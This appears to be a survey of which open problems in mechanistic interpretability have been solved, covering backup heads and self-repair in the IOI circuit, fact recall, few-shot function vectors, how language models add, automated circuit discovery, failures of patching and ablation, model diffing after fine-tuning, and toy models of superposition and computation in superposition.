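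Researchers have identified two sources of self-repair, in which a model partly compensates for a deleted attention head. One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, so LayerNorm amplifies what remains. This may account for about 30% of the repair. The other source is a small set of MLP neurons that partly erase the head's output and have less to erase once the head is gone. Copy suppression works similarly. If the name mover heads stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object identification (IOI) task to this mechanism.

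Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one pattern lies behind most of these cases. Deleting a component gives a single measurement, which can't distinguish a later component that switches on in response from one that was already pushing the other way. So they varied the strength of the signal. At a dose λ of +1, the upstream component has its normal value. At −1 it has its value on a matched input with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line:

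E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the later component contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at a dose of zero and +4 at a dose of −1. Someone who measured only the first two points would see the component appear to compensate for the lost signal, but it responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. The account also allows for backups that contribute nothing in the intact model because their two influences cancel, for example when own is 3 and γ is −3.

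This is the best available answer to item 2.20, on whether backup behaviour has a general pattern. It is partial, because three of the IOI heads don't fit and most of the evidence comes from a single task.

Item 2.24 concerns Wang and colleagues' guess that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression there too. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may strengthen it. Item 2.25 suggests checking GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout. The discussion under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* includes a second-hand report that GPT-Neo has some backup heads. Both items are partly solved.

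Item 2.19 is about whether the earlier heads in the circuit also have backups. The deletions of whole head types are some evidence that the S-inhibition heads have none outside the circuit. If unknown heads could replace them, the full model should do much better than the circuit when the S-inhibition heads are deleted from both, and it didn't. Heads already in the circuit might still replace one another, so the item is partly solved.

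### IOI in toy models and other networks

Item 3.18 is to train a tiny attention-only model on a version of IOI and compare its solution with GPT-2 Small's. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) used six-token sequences with six possible names. One example is a start marker followed by "John Mary Mary", a separator and the answer "John".

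A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads it was always right. The first head's output pointed mainly in the direction of the sum of the two names, and the second head's in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. Adding them cancels the wrong name:

(John + Mary) + (John − Mary) = 2 × John.

GPT-2 Small does the same job by passing information through several layers of heads, so the toy solution is much simpler. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks makes circuits in large models more complex than any one task requires. A simpler explanation is that the toy task has only two sentence patterns. All 60 possible sequences also appeared in every training batch, so the perfect score isn't evidence that the model could handle a new pair of names.

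The item is only partly solved, because the account of the two heads comes mostly from reading their attention patterns, weights and outputs. Item 3.19 is about whether other solutions are possible. A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the task. It did rely on passing information between layers, because its accuracy fell by almost 100% when Adhikari stopped the second head from using the first head's output to decide where to attend. But Adhikari didn't compare random seeds or add MLPs, so this item is also only partly solved. Item 3.22, on a three-layer model, is unanswered.

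Two other follow-ups have partial answers. Item 2.18 is about whether the circuit reappears in copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random seeds. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* links only to a volunteer's document, though Merullo and co-workers found a similar circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Item 2.28 is about sentences that mislead the model. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the example makes both names appear twice, and Wang and colleagues found that the model then rates the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. Jatin Nainani and co-workers found in 2024 that the model reuses the whole circuit on such variants, with some extra connections, even where the simple procedure should fail.

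The spreadsheet lists no finished work on how duplicate token heads recognise duplicates (2.21), how GPT-Neo does IOI (2.22) or what the MLPs contribute (2.27).

### Continuing a sequence

Item 2.2 is about sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or "Monday, Tuesday". In 2023 Rhys Gould and colleagues described successor heads, which attend to an item such as "Monday" and raise the logit of "Tuesday". They found these heads in models from several families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

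These heads rely partly on features for a number's remainder after division by ten, so numbers that end in the same digit share a feature. When the researchers added and subtracted these features, the heads' outputs changed accordingly. Michael Lan, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez then studied the rest of the circuit in GPT-2 Small. They found that sequences of numerals, number words and months share heads that detect the members of a sequence and a later head, L9H1, that produces the next one. Ablations supported these roles, so the item is solved. The main open question is how the early layers build the features.

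### Recalling a fact

Item 2.7 is about how a model completes a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Just before the list appeared, Kevin Meng and co-workers had used activation patching to show that the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token matter most. Nanda wanted to know which heads and neurons were responsible.

Mor Geva and co-workers traced the information in 2023 by blocking attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. They described three steps:

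1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at its last token. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include Paris, iron and tourism.
2. Attention carries the relation, here "is in the city of", to the final position.
3. In later layers, attention heads retrieve the matching fact from the subject's position.

In 2024, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Nanda found that the last step is more complicated, with several components contributing independently. Some heads respond mainly to the subject and others mainly to the relation, and each group raises the logits of many plausible answers. Both groups raise the logit of the right answer, so it ends up highest when their contributions are added.

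None of this explains how the MLPs look up a fact. Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts published in December 2023. They chose a very simple kind of fact, which of three sports an athlete plays, and studied it in Pythia 2.8B. Early attention layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name, and by about the sixth layer a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream. The lookup therefore happens in about five MLP layers, which contain roughly 50,000 neurons.

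They could not decode it further. One hypothesis was that individual neurons each recognise particular athletes, and another was that some layers turn each name into an arbitrary code that later layers look up. Neither matched the results in its simple form. The researchers came to suspect that there may be little more to find. An algorithm such as addition has intermediate results, but nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network may have to store each such fact separately.

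If they are right, a short explanation of the lookup may not exist. The problem is partly solved, since researchers understand how a fact moves through the model much better than how the model stores it.

### Learning a task from a few examples

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model will usually continue with "small". Item 2.36 is the problem of explaining how it does this. In 2023 Eric Todd and co-workers averaged the outputs of attention heads over many prompts of this kind and found a small set of heads that carry information about the task. They called the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples, the model often produced an opposite. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson reported similar vectors that year.

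Induction heads were the obvious alternative explanation for few-shot learning, since they can also use earlier examples. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads by ablating each kind in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may be why researchers had attributed so much of few-shot learning to induction heads.

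This problem is partly solved. Function vectors show where the model represents the task, but it is much less clear how the model infers "opposites" from two examples or how later layers apply the vector to "big".

### Three accounts of addition

Item 2.37 is about how a pretrained language model adds, with two-digit numbers as the suggested case. Many of these models have a single token for each number up to three digits long, so they can produce the whole answer at once. The carrying methods found in toy models that write one digit at a time may therefore not apply.

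In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and co-workers examined how individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and other models contribute to arithmetic. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' performance, and each followed a rough rule. One might respond when the answer lies within a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the logits of all the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer fits the most rules. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics and concluded that the models use no proper algorithm.

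Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark titled their 2025 paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models represent a number a by its size and by waves with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T).

This shape is a kind of helix. When they fitted a helix to the activations and patched it into the model in place of the original activations, the model kept much of its performance. They argued that the models rotate the helix for a by an amount that depends on b, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition, but they could not isolate the exact steps by which the MLPs do this.

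Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. MLPs had been an obstacle to this kind of analysis because an interpretable feature is typically spread over a very large number of neurons, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute. One path through the graph gave a rough estimate of the sum, about 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

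These accounts mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A wave with period 10 encodes the last digit, while the number's size and a slower wave with period 100 give a rough estimate. A neuron that responds to the fast wave will seem to follow a rule about remainders, and one that responds to the size or the slower wave will seem to follow a rule about ranges.

Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Lindsey and colleagues about how a model computes the last digit of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a rotation, which would work the same way for every pair of digits. Lindsey and colleagues found features that behave like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination such as 6 and 9. They studied different models, so both could be right. Testing both explanations on one model, using interventions for which they predict different answers, would help settle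 the question. Until then, the item is partly solved.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues chose every patching experiment by hand. The goal of items 6.13 and 6.47 is to automate this process. Arthur Conmy and colleagues published the standard method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), in 2023. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are what each component sends to later ones.

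1. Choose a task, and pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer.
2. Start at the output and take one incoming edge.
3. Replace what passes along this edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat for every edge, moving back towards the input. The edges that remain are the circuit.

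Both items are solved. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges in this graph. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

Running the model again for each edge is slow, so later methods estimate the effect of each replacement from a gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as an activation changes. If an edge carries z on the original prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, and L is the measure of performance, the effect of the replacement is approximately

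(z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z.

If z is 2, z′ is 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. Two runs of the model and one backward pass give these estimates for every edge. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy found in 2023 that this shortcut, called edge attribution patching, recovered known circuits better than ACDC.

The estimate fails when the gradient at z is unrepresentative. If the output is flat near 2 but changes sharply between 3 and 5, the estimated effect is zero even though the real one is large. Michael Hanna and co-workers reduced this problem with EAP-IG, a version that averages the gradient at several points between the two values. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, instead treats the choice of edges as an optimisation problem. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024)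 describes a method that calculates the relevance of one component to another, and also tests it on IOI.

#### Scores on a common benchmark

For years, researchers judged these methods by whether they recovered known circuits like the one for IOI, even though that circuit is incomplete. *MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which was designed to compare methods more fairly. Its IOI task has 40,000 examples, and a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Other tasks cover arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

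One part of the benchmark scores how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. Gradient-based methods, particularly EAP-IG, and methods that learn which edges to keep did best on this part. The other part tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in a sum. A supervised method that learns a direction in the activations from examples of the variable did best there, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

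A high score means the chosen edges are enough to reproduce the behaviour under one kind of ablation. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores can change considerably with the details of the ablation. Item 6.46, finding a quantitative test of whether something is a true circuit, is therefore partly solved.

The methods also return a list of edges without explaining what the edges do. Language-model agents might be able to explain them, but IOI is now a poor test of that ability because a model can recall the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answin which GPT-5 describes the circuit from published work, including the head numbers. The answer makes two mistakes. It credits the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, and it says the S-inhibition heads lower the wrong name's logit, when they mainly redirect the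 name movers' attention.

### When patching and ablation mislead

Nanda also wanted examples of techniques failing. The four items in this group require only such examples, and researchers have found plenty, so all four are solved.

**Activation patching (6.5).** Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Copying either one from a good run into a corrupted run restores the answer, so both look important. If the answer needs both heads, the results are reversed. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described a subtler failure that can arise when researchers patch a single direction. The direction may have one part that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching it then changes the answer through a route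 the model doesn't ordinarily use. Other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

**Causal scrubbing (6.6).** In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues built small examples in which a wrong explanation passes causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable improves the output on some inputs and worsens it on others, so average performance stays the same.

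**Ablation (6.7).** Backup heads are the standard case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring single components in the intact model cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows.

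They tested this on the eight documented backup heads for IOI, measuring how often a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 50%. Their method scored 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score dropped to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The method also partly addresses item 6.24, on detecting the IOI heads automatically, although someone must first supply the name movers.

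**One kind of ablation failing where others work (6.8).** Rushing and Nanda give an example from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only LayerNorm can respond to the loss of a head. Setting a head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising that logit. In those cases, zeroing shrank the norm of the residual stream so much that LayerNorm's rescaling raised the logit more than the loss of the head lowered it.

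The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues offers a more general explanation. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between them (a dose of 0), and setting it to 3 reverses the difference (a dose of −1). Setting it to zero goes much further in the same direction, to a dose of −4. Replacing it with its average over many inputs usually gives a value closer to 4, but this varies from pair to pair. With both methods, the researcher hasn't chosen how strong the intervention is.

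#### The tuned lens

Item 6.3 concerns a failure of direct logit attribution. The method assumes that one can read the residual stream before the last layer in the same way as after it, which works badly in GPT-Neo. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map, with an offset, for each layer to turn the residual stream there into a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. It gave sensible predictions in models where reading the residual stream directly had failed, including GPT-Neo.

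Because the map is linear, a researcher could apply it to each component's output separately and recover something like direct logit attribution. But the map learns to predict the final answer, and may do so from information that the last layer doesn't use. The item remains only partly solved until someone checks the resulting attributions in GPT-Neo against ablations.

### Comparing two models

The remaining problems are about how models differ, especially before and after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Fine-tuning changes surprisingly little in many cases.

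Samyak Jain and co-workers studied how fine-tuning affects a model's earlier abilities, using toy models, in 2023. A fine-tuned model could appear to have lost an ability, yet relearn it much faster than it would from scratch. Pruning a few neurons could also restore the ability. They concluded that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability without removing it.

Nikhil Prakash and co-workers found something similar in a language model in 2024. Versions of Llama 7B fine-tuned on mathematics were better than the original at tracking which object was in which box, though they used mostly the same circuit. The researchers patched activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, which raised the original's performance and let them identify the parts responsible. The improvement came mainly from better handling of positional information.

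Other researchers compare two models by training one sparse dictionary on the activations of both, then looking for features that only one model uses. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and co-workers found a simpler method for narrow fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. The effect weakened when the training data also included ordinary text, so the method may work less well on fine-tuning for general use.

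| Item | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5.15 | What happens inside a toy model during fine-tuning? | Solved: the wrapper is a recurring pattern, and it passed causal tests |
| 5.16 | How does performance change on the original training data? | Partly solved: researchers have measured forgetting, but mostly with benchmarks in place of the original data |
| 5.17 | How does the model differ on text like the fine-tuning data? | Partly solved, for a few tasks and for narrow fine-tuning |
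| 5.18 | Can patching between the two models recover performance? | Solved, for tracking objects |
| 5.19 | Do neurons respond to different texts after fine-tuning? | Superseded: researchers now compare learned features |
| 5.21 | Does anything change suddenly during fine-tuning? | Solved: Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-workers found a sudden change in 2025 as a model learned to give harmful answers |
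| 6.49 | Can a tool find the differences between any two models from their outputs? | Partly solved: comparing scores is easy, but the scores don't identify the mechanism behind a difference |
| 6.54 | Can a tool compare the insides of two models with the same structure? | Solved, most clearly for narrow fine-tuning |
| 6.58 | Can patching locate the cause of one model's advantage? | Solved, by the same experiment as 5.18 |

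Items 5.20, 6.50 to 6.53 and 6.55 to 6.57 are suggestions for further exploration, so they have no answers of their own to judge.

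## What became of the toy-model questions about superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check directly how the model stores them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data with features they chose themselves, so they could see which direction represented each feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. It then approximately reconstructs x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

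Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

When five equally important features are each present 5% of the time and the network has two dimensions, it arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Suppose that the directions have length 1, that b is zero and that only feature 1 is present, at full strength. The output for each feature is then the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's, after the ReLU:

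| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The ReLU removes negative interference without weakening active features. A negative bias can also reduce positive interference. If b is −0.1 and the directions are slightly longer to compensate, features 2 and 5 drop to 0.24 while feature 1 stays at 1. A bias of −0.45 would remove the interference completely, but then a feature with a strength of 0.5 would come out as 0.28.

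The pentagon works badly when features 1 and 3 are both present. They largely cancel each other, while feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each. The outputs for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19, so the largest output is for a feature that is absent. But only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features, so such errors add little to the loss. If each feature were present half the time, 81% of inputs would contain at least two.

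Elhage and colleagues also defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, and five features at 2/5 each fill the two dimensions exactly. Two features that point in opposite directions get 1/2 each, and the corners of a tetrahedron get 3/4. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at a few fractions like these. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

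### The paper's fourteen open questions

The paper closes with 14 questions for later work:

| Question | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a statistical test for superposition? | Partly solved | One measure exists, but someone must recover the features first |
| Can one control whether superposition occurs? | Partly solved | Several methods work in toy models |
| Does any model of superposition have an exact solution? | Partly solved | Special cases do |
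| How realistic are the toy models? | Partly solved | Language models show superposition, but perhaps not the same geometry |
| Can one estimate how important and how rare real features are? | Partly solved | Only by treating tokens as the features |
| Does superposition go away with scale? | Partly solved | Not in the output matrices of models up to 70 billion parameters |
| What is the most principled definition? | Partly solved | Researchers have proposed one but not agreed on it |
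| How important are polysemantic neurons? | Superseded | Researchers now mostly study features learned by sparse autoencoders, a form of the sparse coding that the paper proposed |
| How many features should one expect in superposition? | Partly solved | There are theoretical bounds but no reliable counts |
| Do its sudden changes relate to those in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements? | Probably unanswered | The paper notes only a resemblance |
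| How does superposition relate to non-robust features, which small changes to the input can disrupt? | Partly solved | The connection is less simple than it first appeared |
| How much useful computation can happen in superposition? | Partly solved | Theory is well ahead of experiments on trained networks |
| What if features are not independent? | Partly solved | The answers come mainly from toy models |
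| Can models use non-linear representations effectively? | Solved | Some small recurrent networks do |

### Does superposition go away with scale?

To study the effect of scale, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) made some of the toy model's features much more common than others and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to zero, while a modified version pushes every direction towards length 1, so that the network represents all the features.

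With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features without interference and ignores the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.5, doubling the width cuts the loss by about 29%.

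With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. If a network packs ν directions of length 1 into m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, for example, so the bound is 0.00128 and 1/m is 0.00130. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the interference. In the toy model the loss halved as well, for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven.

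Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the matrix that produces the logits as its direction. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they separated out the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

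The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the pattern would appear even if training had not arranged the tokens. The loss exponent is more informative, but wider models in these families also tend to be deeper. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to shrink at a similar rate, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the final matrix but do not identify what drives scaling in the whole network.

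*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the causes. In the Pythia models, the loss fits a sum of four terms,

L = L₀ + A/m + B/ℓ + C/t^(1/3),

where L₀ is the unavoidable loss, ℓ is the number of layers and t is training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) likewise connects superposition with the way loss falls during training. These results make the explanation more plausible, but a direct test would be to change the interference in a language model of fixed width and see whether its loss changes as predicted.

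This work is also relevant to item 5.32, on whether smooth scaling laws are averages of many sudden improvements. The quantization model, in which a network either has a skill or lacks it, corresponds to weak superposition. With strong superposition, a smooth curve doesn't require sudden improvements, because every feature is present and widening the network gradually reduces the interference between features.

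Superposition persists in models with 70 billion parameters, at least in how they store their vocabularies, but the interference is weaker than in smaller models. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of more abstract features, because nobody knows how many there are.

### How much can a network compute in superposition?

In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, Nanda distinguished storing existing features in a narrow space from computing new ones with too few neurons. He found the second much more confusing and considered it more important for reverse engineering.

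Elhage and colleagues studied computation in superposition by training networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. One absolute value normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons should be enough for only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, each neuron helped compute several absolute values, and the network approximated more than 20 of them.

One trick in the weights protects the more important input at the expense of the other. Suppose a neuron reads the more important input, A, with weight 2 and the other, B, with weight −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which gives the correct 1 for B and adds only 0.25 to A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct 1 for A but adds 4 to B. A second neuron then lowers B's output so far that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

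#### Limits from theory

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose the task of deciding, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. This task has many more outputs than inputs. For two features x and y, the output is ReLU(x + y − 1), which equals 1 only if both are 1.

A network can share neurons by connecting each one to a random set of features and making it fire when at least two of them are present. To check for features A and B, it averages the neurons connected to both. If both features are present, all of these neurons fire. If A is present with some other feature C instead of B, only the few neurons also connected to C fire, so the average stays low.

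Hänni and colleagues proved that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough to compute the AND of every pair of m sparse features, ignoring logarithmic factors and allowing a small error. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100. They also designed layers that correct errors before they build up, which let a deep network of width d imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit with a width of roughly a million.

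*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds. To compute m′ outputs, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. For the 499,500 pairs, that is a few thousand, far more than 100. The results don't conflict, because Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition too, whereas Hänni and colleagues give each output its own place. Adler and Shavit argue that their setup is closer to a layer inside a real network, which has to pass on its results in compressed form.

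A network needs much less capacity to store features than to compute with them. The number of dimensions needed to store m′ sparse features can grow as slowly as log m′. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this difference that models probably face strong pressure to use as few neurons as possible. It also reports that networks trained on the pairs task learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the proofs. A proof that some network can do a task with a sparse circuit is therefore not evidence that training will find the same solution.

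#### A toy model that seemed to show it

In 2025 Dan Braun and co-workers introduced a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In their task, each target contained a small mixture of the other inputs as well as the ReLU. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) found that the network gained its advantage over simple baselines by fitting this mixture. Without the mixture, the network did no better than the baselines, and within limits a stronger mixture gave it a larger advantage.

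Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then changed the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power. This might help because it can favour attempting all the functions over ignoring half of them. For example, a network could compute half the functions perfectly and have an error of 1 on the others, or it could have an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first option has the lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 versus 0.5).

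The trained network gave each input its own small group of neurons, and the groups overlapped. Replacing the learned groups with a hand-designed code tested this explanation. The loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network, which is good evidence that the explanation covers most of the solution.

The original absolute-value experiment is open to a similar doubt because its hidden layer was smaller than its input. According to *Compressed Computation*, this makes it hard to tell computation in superposition from the kind of compression that Braun and co-workers studied. Evidence from language models is only beginning to appear. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and saw signs of error correction for individual features. Hänni and colleagues' deep networks depend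 on this kind of error correction.

### Representations that are not single directions

Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks would tend to avoid non-linear representations. Item 4.17 is to find a network that learns one. Róbert Csordás and co-workers did so in 2024 by training recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running memory, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks distinguished positions in the sequence by scale instead of direction, storing each successive token at a different order of magnitude.

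A decimal works similarly. The number 0.742 contains the digits 7, 4 and 2, but no linear function of it gives the second digit. To get that digit, one has to read the 7, subtract 0.7 and multiply by ten. Csordás and colleagues called these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They tested the explanation by learning the scale for each position and using it to replace individual tokens in the memory. Item 4.17 is therefore solved. Larger networks did use linear representations on the same task, so the result may depend on a shortage of space.

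In language models, the exceptions found so far are milder. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Intervening on these circles changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A linear map can still find the plane each circle lies in, but neither of the plane's two directions means anything by itself, so a feature can need more than one direction.

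In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that twists through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's maximum length. The curve can be described as many overlapping features, each for a range of lengths, or as one continuous quantity, so the number of features depends on the description. This partly solves item 4.18, on networks without a discrete number of features.

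Work on algorithmic tasks solves item 4.20, which is to find a task for which networks can learn different sets of features. Networks trained on modular addition differ in the frequencies they use, and only some models that track shuffled objects learn whether the combined shuffle is odd or even. Item 4.19 is to find a network whose activations nobody could break down into independently understandable parts. None of these examples qualifies, because a circle or a curve is an understandable part.

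### Exact solutions, measures and controls

In the comments on the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for two features in one dimension, without the bias. He found an arrangement that the paper had missed, in which two common, important features share almost the same direction. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and co-workers derived a formula for the loss when the features are extremely sparse, and showed that regular polygons are among the arrangements where training can come to rest in two dimensions. The general case still has no exact solution.

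*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure that also works on real networks. It estimates the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread among them. Five equally active features count as five, so the pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension. A rarely active feature adds very little to the count. The measure is only as good as the autoencoder, which may split one feature into several or miss it completely.

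Researchers can reduce superposition in toy models in several ways. A penalty on the hidden activations removes it but raises the loss. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger changed the architecture and training of their toy models so that each neuron responded to a single feature, and in at least some cases this did not reduce performance.

Adversarial training also seemed a promising way to reduce superposition. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a mistake, and interference between features makes such mistakes easier to cause. In the pentagon, slightly raising features 2 and 5 also raises the output for feature 1. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on these examples reduced superposition, but removing it completely required changes about 80% as large as the input.

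*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that the link between superposition and robustness in toy models does not always carry over to more realistic networks. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy. Adversarial training is therefore not a reliable way to control superposition outside toy models.

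### Small changes to the toy model

**Dropout (4.1).** The problem is to find out whether dropout gives individual hidden dimensions a special status, known as a privileged basis. Without dropout, rotating all the directions together leaves the output unchanged, so no dimension is special. Suppose dropout randomly sets one of two dimensions to zero and doubles the other to compensate. A feature of strength 1 that lies along one axis then comes out as either 2 or 0, while one halfway between the axes always comes out as 1. The loss now depends on the rotation, so dropout does create a privileged basis, and in this example it favours features that are spread across dimensions. Lewis Smith also concluded that dropout creates a privileged basis, based on experiments linked in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*.

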